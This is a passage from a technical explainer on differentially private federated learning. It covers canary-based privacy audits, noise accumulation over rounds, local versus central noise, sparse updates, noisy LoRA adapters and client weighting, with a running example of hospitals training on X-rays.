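A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and only if the software follows the proof. An audit gives a lower limit by attacking the software itself. The auditor adds an artificial record, called a canary, to the training data in about half of many runs, and has a detector guess from each output whether the canary was there. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out this procedure for testing differential privacy libraries. The membership limits, solved for ε, turn the detector's success into a number:

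ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Suppose the detector finds the canary in 400 of the 1,000 runs that contain it and raises ten false alarms in 1,000 runs without it. The formula gives 3.7, but the measured rates could be partly due to chance. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) therefore uses a lower confidence limit for the true positive rate and an upper one for the false positive rate. With 95% intervals, the result drops to about 3.0.

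An audit that needs thousands of training runs is impractical for most federated systems, and the one that exposed the batch-size error described earlier used 200,000 models. Andrew and colleagues needed only one run because they planted 1,000 clients at once, each sending an update in a random direction. Two random directions in a space of millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the planted updates barely interfere with one another or with real ones. They then measured how closely each planted direction matched the model. Adding these clients to 341,000 real ones lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

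In this experiment, a trusted server added the noise, and the privacy guarantee covered all of each client's data. The table compares the proved ε with a 95% lower limit and with Andrew and colleagues' estimate, which is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

| Proved ε | Lower limit, all rounds seen | Estimate, all rounds seen | Lower limit, final model only | Estimate, final model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
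| 300 | 6.24 | 382 | 1.11 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 5.05 | 89 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 2.7 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

The lower limit can never exceed 6.24 here, because even 1,000 correct answers can't rule out an error rate of about 0.2%. The figures at ε = 30 are low for a different reason. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the round in which a client took part, but the audit's detector isn't given the round. It searches all 2,048 rounds for the best match, and chance matches hide the real one. A server that receives noisy weights directly from North knows when North took part, so these low figures don't show that North is protected from that server.

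*CANIFE* (2022) also measured much less leakage than the proved ε of 50 allowed when training on a collection of tweets. It paused federated training at intervals, designed one canary record for the current model and ran 100 attack trials.

Newer audits have narrowed the gap, at least for training on one machine. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited DP-SGD on small photographs with an observer who sees every noisy gradient. Earlier one-run methods turn each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess. Their method instead adds up the evidence from all steps and fits normal distributions to the scores with and without the canary. At a proved ε of 8, this raised the lower limit to 6.65, from 4.70 and 3.33 with two earlier methods. The proved value was therefore not very pessimistic for this observer.

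Their audit also caught three deliberate errors in software that claimed ε = 8:

| Error | True ε | Measured lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Noise set for half the actual clipping length | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| Sampling rate twice the stated one | 18.9 | 16.2 |

One of the earlier methods missed all three errors and the other missed one. This audit might also miss a smaller error, since even correct software scored 1.35 below its true value.

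The choice of canary affects an audit's result. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) tuned canary images to be easy to detect, which raised the measured limits at larger budgets but helped less consistently at ε = 1, where the noise hides most of the signal. For language models, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) generated artificial texts that resemble the private ones. Auditors can read these texts and plant them repeatedly without exposing anyone's data.

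### How large a budget is worth having

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226, 2025) does not give a single ε that is safe for every use. It arranges the evaluation as a pyramid, with ε and the protected unit at the top. The protection they offer depends on the levels below, which include the correctness of the software, the trust placed in each party and the security of the original data, so a hospital that checks only ε leaves most of the evaluation undone.

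Defenders of large budgets point to measured leakage. Andrew et al.'s estimate for the final model fell from 4.6 without noise to 0.57 at a proved ε of 30, and they note that practitioners also find a little noise enough to prevent most memorisation. The reconstruction limits also support using large budgets against attackers who know little in advance. Accuracy is another reason for large budgets, and You et al. chose ε = 10 because they considered models trained with smaller budgets too inaccurate to use.

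A low leakage measurement reflects only the attack used, and a better attack may reveal more. At ε = 8, changing only the statistics raised the measured leakage from 3.33 to 6.65. Andrew and colleagues warn that their estimate is not a formal bound on the worst case. Their reassuring figures also depend on nobody seeing the intermediate models, but in federated training the server and the other clients usually see them.

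The privacy budget North needs depends largely on whether being in the archive is itself a secret. If the archive covers everyone who had a routine chest X-ray, membership reveals little, and a valid total of ε = 10 still makes it very hard for a stranger to recover an image. If every patient in the archive has HIV, membership reveals the diagnosis. A detector that finds 37% of those patients with a 1% false-alarm rate would do real harm, and North would need a budget closer to ε = 1.

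## Why accuracy falls as noisy models are averaged again and again

A hospital that chooses a small ε gets a less accurate model. Averaging removes part of the noise in each round, but the rest stays in the shared model, which every client uses to start the next round.

When North, East and West each add noise with standard deviation σ to all d weights, the noise in the server's mean has a squared length of about dσ²/N. Each hospital then starts training from this noisy mean. Training removes some of the error, because the noise has raised the loss on the hospital's X-rays and gradient descent lowers it again. The remaining error is in all three models, so the next average can't reduce it, and the hospitals add new noise on top of it.

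### How much noise remains

A quadratic loss shows how these effects balance. Let the loss be λ/2 times the squared distance between the weights and the best weights. One gradient step of size η multiplies that distance by 1 − ηλ, so K local steps multiply it by r = (1 − ηλ)^K. New noise is independent of the old error, so the expected squared distance e_t follows the rule

e_{t+1} = r² · e_t + dσ²/N.

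After T rounds this gives

e_T = r^(2T) · e_0 + (dσ²/N) · (1 − r^(2T)) / (1 − r²).

The first term is what remains of the initial error, and the second is the accumulated noise. With constant σ, the noise levels off at dσ²/(N(1 − r²)). This is 1.3 times the noise of a single round if r = 0.5, 5.3 times if r = 0.9 and 50 times if r = 0.99. If r = 1, training corrects nothing and the noise grows in proportion to T.

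The loss of a neural network curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, so r varies with direction. Noise drifts further along the flat directions, but a given distance there raises the loss less. In the quadratic model with small steps, these two effects cancel, so each direction eventually adds about σ²/(4NηK) to the loss whatever its curvature, although flat directions take longer to reach that level. The total increase in loss therefore grows with the number of weights, even though the choice of σ does not depend on d.

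### The best number of rounds

With a fixed total budget μ, the hospitals must increase σ² in proportion to the planned number of rounds, so σ² = TΔ²/μ². The squared distance becomes

e_T = r^(2T) · e_0 + T · (dΔ²/(Nμ²)) · (1 − r^(2T)) / (1 − r²).

Suppose the three hospitals train a million weights that start at a distance of 10 from the best ones. In each round they take one gradient step of size 1 on their full archives, with every image's gradient clipped to length 1, so Δ = 1/10,000. Let r be 0.9, assume clipping causes no bias, and set the total budget at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, or μ = 0.27.

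| Rounds | Left of the initial error | Accumulated noise | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 0.05 | 81.0 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 2.1 | 14.3 |
| 21 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

The best choice is 21 rounds. Training for 100 rounds leaves the model almost four times as far off, measured by squared distance, because the hospitals had to add more noise in every round. The optimum is roughly

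T ≈ ln( e_0 · (1 − r²) · ln(1/r²) · Nμ²/(dΔ²) ) / ln(1/r²),

so it rises only with the logarithm of the number of clients or the budget. With a total ε of 10, it moves from 21 rounds to 40, and the squared distance at the optimum drops from 6.3 to 0.2.

Under linear accounting, σ grows in proportion to T. The best number of rounds then falls to 8, and the squared distance rises to 31, five times the value under Gaussian accounting.

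These optima assume a constant step size. If the clients instead send noisy gradients and the server uses a step of 1/(λt) in round t, the final error for the quadratic loss is the mean of the T averaged noise vectors divided by λ. Its expected squared length is dσ²/(Nλ²T), and T cancels because σ² grows in proportion to T. In the example, the squared distance is 4.6 for any number of rounds.

Kim and colleagues proved a bound with the same behaviour for smooth, strongly convex losses. Their bound on the excess loss is proportional to (1 + dσ²)/T when the noise is large. With a fixed local budget, the bound levels off as T grows, at a constant that depends on d, so more training isn't guaranteed to bring the model to the minimum.

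*On the Practicality of Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) found the same plateau for federated averaging with Gaussian noise and shrinking steps. For Laplace noise under linear accounting, where the variance grows as T², the paper proved that the error bound eventually rises, so some finite number of rounds is best. It tested this on a linear model with only 11 weights that predicts interest rates on loans. At ε = 1, the loss was lowest with ten rounds, at 27.4, and the highest loss for any choice up to 100 rounds was 1,963. At ε = 5, the loss was lowest with 30 rounds, at 23.1. Without noise, it was lowest with 100 rounds, at 22.6.

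### What an untrusted server costs

When each client adds its own noise, the noise in the mean has a variance of Δ²/(Nμ²) per weight. A trusted server can provide the same privacy with a variance of Δ²/(N²μ²), which is N times smaller. *Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022) gives the same ratio for averaging one number per client. For a Rényi loss of R at order α, the squared error is αΔ²/(2NR) with local noise and αΔ²/(2N²R) with central noise.

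Over many rounds the gap is slightly smaller than N, because a trusted server's lower noise makes more rounds worthwhile and each extra round uses part of the privacy budget. The table repeats the earlier example with the best number of rounds in each case.

| Hospitals | Best rounds, local noise | Squared distance | Best rounds, central noise | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 6.3 | 26 | 2.5 |
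| 300 | 43 | 0.12 | 70 | 0.0006 |

For convex losses, the lower bounds behind the rates of Lowy and Razaviyayn show that no algorithm in a broad class can close this gap. The class includes algorithms that rely on the standard composition theorems. The table lists the privacy terms in these rates beside the error that limited data cause even without noise, and adds the rates for strongly convex losses.

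| Loss | Error from limited data | Added by privacy, no trusted server | Added by privacy, trusted server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 1/√(mN) | √d/(εm√N) | √d/(εmN) |
| Strongly convex | 1/(mN) | d/(ε²m²N) | d/(ε²m²N²) |

Without a trusted server, privacy adds little error when d is below about ε²m, because the error from limited data is then larger. For North, with m = 10,000 and ε = 1, that limit is about 10,000 weights. With a million weights and a strongly convex loss, the error from privacy is about 100 times the error from limited data. Recruiting more hospitals reduces both errors at the same rate, so the ratio stays at 100, whereas with a trusted server it falls as hospitals join. Lowy and Razaviyayn also reached the central rates with an untrusted server by adding a trusted shuffler, which permutes the messages so that the server can't tell who sent which.

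*Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* reaches a similar conclusion about the distance between the trained weights and the true ones. For strongly convex losses, the best achievable squared distance is about d/(mN) + d²/(m²Nμ²), up to logarithms. Local noise again multiplies the second term, the privacy term, by N. That term contains d² because the paper lets the gradients' length grow as √d, while Lowy and Razaviyayn hold it fixed.

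The paper's error bound for noisy gradient descent has the same two parts as the quadratic example: an initial error that shrinks geometrically and a noise term proportional to the number of iterations. About ln(dmN) iterations are enough. In a simulated logistic regression with a constant step size, the error at μ = 2 fell at first, then rose sharply above the noiseless curve after about 100 iterations. At μ = 6, the error stayed close to that curve.

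Starting from a better model reduces the number of rounds needed. In the paper's FedHybrid method, each client first trains privately on its own data, and the server averages the results before the noisy gradient rounds begin. The number of rounds then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of clients, instead of the total number of records.

### The convergence bound for NbAFL

Wei and colleagues derived an early bound of this kind for NbAFL, their scheme in which clients add noise to clipped weights. For convex losses, they limit the expected excess loss after T rounds to

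P^T · Θ + (κ₁T/ε + κ₀T²/ε²) · (1 − P^T).

Here Θ is the excess loss at the start, and κ₁ and κ₀ are constants that shrink as N and m grow. If P is below 1, the first term falls with T and the second rises, so the bound is lowest at some number of rounds, and that number increases with ε. The noise terms contain T and T² because the scheme uses linear accounting.

The bound leaves out the number of weights, d, and so misses the main reason large networks lose more accuracy. The expected squared length of the noise should be dσ², but the proof uses Nσ², where N is the number of clients. Wei and colleagues' experiments use 50 clients and a network with 784 inputs, 256 hidden units and 10 outputs, which has about 203,500 weights. With these numbers, the substitution makes the κ₀ term about 4,070 times too small and the κ₁ term about 80 times too small.

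Talaei and Izadi dispute a different step, which depends on the sign of a constant called λ₂. In each round, the loss changes by at most λ₂ times the squared length of the gradient, plus noise terms. With λ as the strength of the penalty that keeps clients near the global weights,

λ₂ = (ρB + ρB²/2 − λ) / λ².

The constant ρ limits how fast the gradient changes, and B, which is at least 1, measures how much the clients' gradients differ. A penalty strong enough that λ exceeds ρB + ρB²/2 makes λ₂ negative.

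Wei and colleagues assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared length of the gradient is at least 2l times the excess loss, for some constant l. They replace the squared length with this smaller quantity, which gives P = 1 + 2lλ₂. The step is valid whenever λ₂ is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. Talaei and Izadi object that an upper bound allows only replacements by something larger, but the term that contains λ₂ does become larger in this case. This is also the only case in which P is below 1 and the bound shows convergence.

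Talaei and Izadi's replacement has the opposite problem. It replaces the gradient's squared length with its largest possible value, β², and this is valid only if λ₂ is zero or positive.

A noise-free example with one client shows the difference. If the loss is w²/2, w starts at 1 and λ = 3, then ρ, B, l and β are all 1, λ₂ is −1/6 and P is 2/3. Each round multiplies w by 3/4, so the loss after three rounds is 0.089. Wei and colleagues' bound is 0.148, which is correctly above the true loss. Talaei and Izadi's bound is 0.5 − 3/6 = 0, which is below the true loss, and it is negative from the fourth round, although this loss can't be negative.

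If λ is below 1.5 in this example, λ₂ is positive and the objection is right. The replacement is then valid, but it grows with T even without noise, so it doesn't show that training works. Talaei and Izadi also correct another constant, λ₁, and restore the clipping length, which was missing from the original bound. Their version still has N in place of d.

In Wei and colleagues' digit experiments, which used 50 clients and 25 rounds, accuracy rose as ε increased from 50 to 60 to 100. For a given ε, the loss was lowest at an intermediate number of rounds. Doubling the clients to 100 at ε = 60 also lowered the loss, but the added clients brought more training data as well as more averaging. When the server picked a random subset of the 50 clients each round, an intermediate subset size worked best.

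These trends fit the theory, but the accuracies don't show how much accuracy would be lost with a valid ε = 50 guarantee, because the sensitivity used in the scheme is too low. With 600 images per client and one visible upload each, the noise in the averaged model has a length of about 0.05C. A guarantee that holds for every loss function would need noise of length about 11C, even with exact calibration and Gaussian accounting, while a clipped model has a length of at most C.

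### Accuracy measured against ε, clients and rounds

Fu, Zhou and colleagues also trained a network with 214,590 weights to recognise handwritten characters from 62 classes. Each of 3,500 clients held one person's handwriting, and 350 took part in each round. The total number of local steps stayed at 240, so more steps per round meant fewer noisy uploads.

| Total ε (δ = 10^-4) | Best number of local steps per round | Accuracy with that number | Accuracy with the worst number |
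|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 46.6% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 12 | 63.5% | 5.2% |
| 30 | 12 | 67.8% | 35.0% |
| No noise | 2 | 74.7% | 70.9% |

The number of rounds made little difference without noise, but at ε = 10 it determined whether the network learned anything. Even the best choice, ten rounds, left accuracy 28 percentage points below the noise-free result. Fully meeting these privacy budgets may lower accuracy further, because the noise was calculated as if the difference between two clipped gradients could be no longer than one of them, when it can be twice as long.

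Other experiments don't adjust the number of rounds to the noise. Behnia and colleagues trained with ten clients at ε from 2 to 10, and accuracy rose steadily with ε on three image datasets. They chose their settings, including 50 rounds for CIFAR-10, to give the best accuracy without noise. With fewer rounds, the noisy models might have done better.

Noise also slows training. In *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026), a model needed 1,041 rounds to converge without noise and 1,222 when each client added its own noise. If the noise per round stays the same, this 17% increase in rounds raises the total μ by 8%.

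More clients per round improve accuracy if they bring their own data. *Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning* (2025) compared 10 and 20 clients per round over 200 rounds, and accuracy was higher with 20 clients in every block of 40 rounds. The privacy budget was 200, which offers practically no protection, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of averaging.

Splitting the same data among more clients, however, increases the privacy error. If the total number of records M = mN is fixed, Lowy and Razaviyayn's privacy term for strongly convex losses becomes dN/(ε²M²), so ten times as many clients means ten times the privacy error. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* reports the same pattern for neural networks at μ = 2, where the accuracy of all four methods fell on both digits and photographs as the number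 of clients rose from 100 to 1,000.

Part of that drop comes from training on few records, not from noise. Models trained this way tend to have a systematic error that all the clients share, and averaging can't remove it. The paper's bound for federated averaging includes a d²/m² term for this error, which doesn't shrink as clients join.

### When the clients' data differ

Long local training is harmful when the hospitals' data differ. Suppose a model has one weight, and North's loss is w²/2 while East's is 3(w − 1)²/2. Their sum is lowest at w = 0.75. If each hospital trains until it reaches its own minimum, they send 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. Averaging after every small step avoids this error, but it takes many more messages, all of which need noise, so a small privacy budget favours long local training.

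Either local training or privacy noise can cause the larger error. In one of Lowy and Razaviyayn's experiments, 25 clients classified digits as odd or even, and each client had only one odd and one even digit. In their private algorithm, each client sends one noisy gradient per round. For ε of 12 or more, this algorithm beat federated averaging without noise, so local training caused more error than the privacy noise. In another experiment, seven clients each held records of people at one obesity level. The noisy gradient method beat noisy local training by 10 to 30% at every privacy budget tested.

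In theory, differences between participants' data need not make the privacy error worse for convex losses. Lowy and Razaviyayn's algorithms came close to the optimal rates for smooth losses, with the largest gap for losses that are not strongly convex. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* later closed the gap with algorithms that reach the optimal error.

### Who loses the most accuracy

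Small clients contribute far less to a private model than you would expect from their share of the records. One X-ray has 100 times as much influence on the average gradient of a clinic with 100 images as on North's, so the clinic has to add 100 times as much noise. If the server weights clients by their number of records, the clinic and North add the same amount of noise to the joint model, although the clinic has only a hundredth as many images.

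The lower bound in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* expresses this as an effective sample size. Up to constants and logarithms, a client with m records counts as

min(m, m²μ²/d)

records. For a model with 1,000 weights and μ = 0.5, the values are as follows.

| Records at the client | Effective records |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 250 |
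| 100 | 2.5 |

Ten clinics with 1,000 records each therefore count as only 2,500 records together, a quarter of what one hospital with all 10,000 would contribute. This doesn't hurt the clinics if their patients resemble everyone else's, because they receive the same joint model as the large hospitals. A clinic with unusual patients is hurt most, because its data have almost no influence on that model.

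The privacy guarantee itself limits how well the joint model can learn to recognise rare groups within a large archive. Suppose North has three X-rays of a rare form of pneumonia and no other hospital has any. Without those three images, the joint model would have a 10% chance of recognising a particular new case. If the total budget is μ = 0.27 for one record, it is 3μ = 0.80 for three, so including them can raise that chance to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.1) + 0.80), or 32%. With one image the limit is 16%, and with ten it is 92%. No training method can do better at this budget, because a model that clearly recognised the rare form would reveal that the archive contained it.

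Somewhat larger groups lose accuracy because noise forces training to stop early. Suppose a weight matters for only 1% of the images. In the quadratic example, the average loss curves only a hundredth as much in that direction, so r is 0.999 instead of 0.9. After the 21 rounds that are best for the model as a whole, an ordinary weight has moved 89% of the way to its best value, but this one has moved only 2%. The hospitals could train for longer if there were no privacy noise, but with a fixed privacy budget, each round they add to help the rare group increases the noise for all patients.

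## Sharing fewer parameters and placing the noise unevenly

The length of the noise in a shared model grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a hospital can reduce it by sending fewer numbers. It can also divide the same total privacy budget unevenly, adding less noise where noise does the most harm. But the best choice of what to send, or where to add less noise, usually depends on the hospital's data, so the choice itself can reveal something about a patient.

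### Sparse updates and sketches

If North sends only 10,000 of its million weight changes, the noise length falls from 1,000σ to 100σ at the same σ. But if North picks the positions at random, it has gained nothing by the end of the run. A random 1% of the coordinates has about a tenth of the update's length, so North can lower C by a factor of ten. However, it needs 100 rounds to cover all the weights, and 100 releases require ten times as much noise in each. Each weight ends up with the same noise as if North had sent the whole update once.

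Sparse updates help when a few weights account for most of the update. If 1% of the weights account for 90% of its squared length, sending only those keeps 95% of the length with a tenth of the noise. Choosing the weights with the largest changes can reveal private data, because their positions depend on the X-rays and are sent without noise. If only a certain X-ray could push weight number 17 into the top 10,000, seeing that weight on the list proves the X-ray was in the archive, however noisy the weight's value is. North can instead pick the weights that moved most between earlier global models, which already contain noise, or use public images to choose them.

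A count sketch compresses a vector without choosing positions from the data. It has l rows of m counters. Each row randomly assigns every coordinate to one of its counters and adds the coordinate's value to that counter with a random sign. The sum of several sketches is the sketch of the summed vectors, so the server can average sketches and then estimate a coordinate as the median of its l counters, each multiplied by the coordinate's sign in that row. Zhang, Xie and Yin (2024), in *Private and Communication-Efficient Federated Learning based on Differentially Private Sketches*, clip the gradient, sketch it and add Gaussian noise to every counter. Their server keeps only the k largest coordinates it recovers.

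The sketch reduces bandwidth but not noise. Each coordinate appears in all l rows, so each counter needs √l times as much noise, and taking the median across rows roughly cancels that factor. With five rows, a recovered coordinate has about 1.2 times the noise it would have if North had sent it directly. The server could also keep the k largest entries of an ordinary noisy vector without using more of the privacy budget, since that is post-processing.

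Zhang and colleagues also set the sensitivity too low. Their value, C√l, assumes that neighbouring gradients differ in one coordinate, but one X-ray usually changes all of them. Even a single coordinate can change by 2C, from C to −C. Changes to coordinates that share a counter can also add up. With a million weights and 10,000 counters per row, about 100 coordinates share each counter, so a change of length 2C spread evenly over them with matching signs moves the counter by 20C. Clipping the finished sketch to length C would give a valid sensitivity bound of 2C.

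### Private layers and class prototypes

North could keep some layers private, such as the last one, and share the rest. The private layers never leave the hospital, so they need no noise themselves, but they can undermine record-level protection for the shared layers. The analysis of DP-SGD treats the current weights as known, so one X-ray affects only its own clipped gradient. If North trains its last layer without noise, the X-ray's influence on that layer also changes the gradients of all the other images in the next step. For a batch of B images, the sum of the clipped gradients can then change by up to 2BC instead of C. North can avoid this by training the private layer with noise as well, or by training it only after the last upload. It can also clip the whole update, which limits a record's total effect, however it arises.

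In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, clients send only class prototypes, the average feature vectors of each class, which makes the message much smaller still. The clients also add more noise to some features than to others. The squared privacy losses of two groups of coordinates add up (μ² = μ_A² + μ_B²), so with a fixed total budget, less noise on one group requires more on the other. The scheme gives the 103 selected features 45% less noise than a uniform scheme would and the other 409 features 55% more, not counting the privacy budget used to select the features.

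The total squared noise nearly doubles, so the trade-off is worthwhile only if the client selects the right features. At a total ε of 1 over 20 rounds, the selection is practically random, as calculated earlier. Random selection can't explain the gains over uniform noise that Wang and colleagues report on three benchmarks. The gains may come from the scheme's other component, which trains the features to have lengths near the clipping threshold, so that clipping distorts them less.

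### Low-rank adapters

Language models are usually too large for clients to fine-tune in full. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a product of two small matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

For a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix and rank r = 8, B is 1,024 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,024. Clients train and send 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. B starts at zero and A at random values.

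Multiplying the two factors causes trouble when both contain noise. If ξ_A and ξ_B are the noise matrices, the adapted layer becomes

W₀ + (B + ξ_B)(A + ξ_A) = W₀ + BA + ξ_B A + Bξ_A + ξ_Bξ_A.

The last term is the product of two noise matrices, so the standard deviation of its entries, σ²√r, grows with the square of σ. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares this term with noise of standard deviation σ added directly to the full matrix. The term's standard deviation is σ√r times as large, or about 2.8 times at r = 8 and σ = 0.99, the noise multiplier the paper gives for ε = 6 on one of its tasks.

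That comparison exaggerates the effect early in training. DP-SGD multiplies the noise by the learning rate and divides it by the batch size. With a rate of 0.05, C = 5 and batches of 200, one step adds noise of about 0.001 to each entry, and the product of the two factors' noise is negligible. But if later training doesn't correct the noise, its size in each factor grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the product grows in proportion to the number of steps. The product overtakes the linear terms once the accumulated noise exceeds the factors' own entries.

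Averaging the factors separately causes a second problem, even without noise. For example, suppose each factor is a single number. If North has B = A = 1 and East has B = A = −1, both adapters add 1 to the weight. But the averaged factors are both zero, so the averaged adapter adds nothing.

Sun and colleagues solve both problems by freezing A at its random starting values and training only B, a method they call FFA-LoRA. The noise is then just ξ_B A, and averaging the B matrices gives exactly the average of the adapters. Clients also send half as many numbers. The method is less flexible, because the update can use only the directions in the fixed A.

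They tested both methods with RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights. Three clients with very different mixtures of classes trained for 1,000 rounds, with record-level noise on everything they sent and δ = 10^-5. The table shows accuracy on two tasks, MNLI and QNLI. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence answers a question.

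| Total ε | MNLI, both factors trained | MNLI, A frozen | QNLI, both factors trained | QNLI, A frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 82.0% | 85.1% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 39.5% | 78.8% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 35.8% | 77.4% | 83.9% | 86.2% |
| 1 | 33.8% | 75.1% | 78.9% | 81.5% |

Freezing A made a large difference only on MNLI, where ordinary LoRA at ε = 1 did little better than guessing among three answers. On the other two tasks, the gain under noise was at most 1.2 percentage points. The product of noises also doesn't explain why ordinary LoRA fell from 81.5% at rank 8 to 58.3% at rank 4 on QNLI at ε = 1, since a lower rank makes the product smaller. FFA-LoRA stayed between 81.9% and 83.0% at all four ranks tested.

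Later work examines the noise that remains after freezing. *DEeR* (2024) measured the linear noise terms ξ_B A and Bξ_A while 12 clients fine-tuned an image model on endoscopy pictures with ordinary LoRA. Both terms kept growing over the rounds at ε = 1, 3 and 6, and grew fastest at the smallest ε. FFA-LoRA removes Bξ_A but not ξ_B A. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) found that the variance of the noise in the update rises with the rank, even when the clipping threshold and noise multiplier stay fixed.

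Other successors try to return to training both factors. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) shows that when the quadratic term dominates, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update falls as 1/σ⁴, compared with 1/σ² for a single gradient. Its method, FedASK, prevents clients from creating that term locally, but does not fix A permanently. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) alternates between A and B during local training and reports better results than earlier private methods. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) chooses the factor separately for each layer as training proceeds.

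Alternating between updates to A and B avoids adding fresh noise to both factors in the same step, but noise left in A from an earlier step still multiplies the noise added to B. Sun and colleagues also found that alternating updates converge slowly.

Researchers disagree about how much LoRA helps under privacy noise. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) cites earlier work on centralised training in which LoRA performed much better than full fine-tuning under noise. Sun and colleagues cite studies in which it was not significantly better, and suggest that the product of noises may be the reason.

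### Noise that changes from round to round

A client that plans T rounds doesn't have to add the same noise in each. Yuan, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Amplitude-Varying Perturbation for Balancing Privacy and Utility in Federated Learning*, multiply the noise variance by a constant ϑ after every round, so that round t has variance ϑ^(t−1)σ². The squared losses of the rounds must add up to μ², which gives the starting variance

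σ² = (Δ²/μ²) · (ϑ − ϑ^(1−T)) / (ϑ − 1).

The paper's own formula contains the same factor in ϑ, but it sets Δ to 2C divided by the number of records, the value that does not hold for clipped weights.

In the quadratic example from the previous section, the client should add more noise at the start and less at the end, because later training corrects early noise but there is no time left to correct late noise. The best schedule multiplies the variance by r each round, where r is the factor by which a round of training shrinks the error. For the three hospitals with r = 0.9 and a total ε of 1, the lowest squared distance is 6.3 with constant noise, reached after 21 rounds, and 4.4 with falling noise, reached after 30. Yuan and colleagues instead expect little noise in the early rounds to help convergence. That could be true of a neural network, where early errors may lead training to a worse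 solution.

*LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with constant noise when training ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 63.7% at ε = 0.2 per round and from 70.6% to 78.5% at ε = 0.5. But by the paper's accounting, the varying noise used 57% more total privacy budget, so the comparison doesn't show a gain at equal privacy.

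### Clients with different budgets

If hospitals choose different values of ε, an equal average gives the noisiest update too much influence. Suppose the updates of North, East and West contain noise with variances 1, 4 and 100. Their plain mean has a variance of 11.7. Weighting each update by one over its variance reduces this to 0.79, the lowest possible value. North gets 79% of the weight, East 20% and West less than 1%.

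The server can't calculate these weights from ε alone. *Noise-Aware Algorithm for Heterogeneous Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Malekmohammadi, Yu and Cao, 2024) shows that the noise in an update also depends strongly on the batch size. With a fixed noise multiplier, the noise variance is inversely proportional to the cube of the batch size, though larger batches also need a larger multiplier. A client might also overstate its ε to gain influence.

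Robust-HDP estimates each client's noise from the updates themselves. The server makes each update a column of a matrix, then uses robust principal component analysis to split the matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part. The low-rank part represents what the clients' updates have in common. "Sparse" here means that a few very noisy clients account for most of the other part. The server uses the squared length of a client's column in the sparse part as its estimate of that client's noise variance. All of this is post-processing, so it uses no extra privacy budget.

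With 20 clients that had different budgets and batch sizes, Robust-HDP beat both plain averaging and weights proportional to ε.

| Dataset | Plain average | Weights proportional to ε | Robust-HDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 75.7% | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.5% | 27.7% | 30.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 30.9% | 35.0% |

In one test on clothing images, it reduced the noise variance in the first average to 0.39, the same as perfect knowledge of the noise would have given. Weights proportional to ε gave 4.6, and plain averaging gave 25.6.

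The method works less well when the clients' data differ, because real differences between updates can look like noise. In a test with 60 clients that all used the same batch size and each had at most eight of the ten digits, Robust-HDP was best in only five of nine privacy settings. Any weighting of this kind also nearly excludes a cautious hospital such as West, so the joint model learns little about its patients if they are unusual.

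*WinFLoRA* (2026) applies client-adaptive weighting to LoRA adapters with different amounts of noise. *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification* (Hong and Duan, 2023) examines clients who choose their own noise. Each client gets the full benefit of its own privacy but bears only part of the lost accuracy, so it adds too much noise. Hong and Duan's server charges each client according to the squared distance between its weights and the average of all clients' weights, and pays it a fixed compensation. In their model, this leads clients to the best joint outcome. In practice, the charge could penalise a hospital whose weights differ because its patients differ from those at other hospitals.

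### A clipping threshold that follows the loss

As mentioned earlier, *DP-LAC* lowers the clipping threshold C during training. The server measures the loss v_t of each global model on public validation data and sets

C_t = C_{t−1} · min(1, v_{t−1}/v_{t−2}).

If the loss falls steadily to half its starting value, C also halves. The threshold can never rise, so a fluctuating loss keeps lowering it. If the loss moves back and forth between 0.5 and 0.4, every fall multiplies C by 0.8, and ten falls reduce it to 11% of its earlier value.

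DP-LAC uses the first round to choose the starting threshold by private vote. Each selected client trains locally, tries several thresholds with simulated noise and finds the one that changes its loss least. It then votes for the nearest of 27 public values. One client can change only one vote, so adding Gaussian noise to the counts protects that client's privacy. The server uses the value with the highest noisy count.

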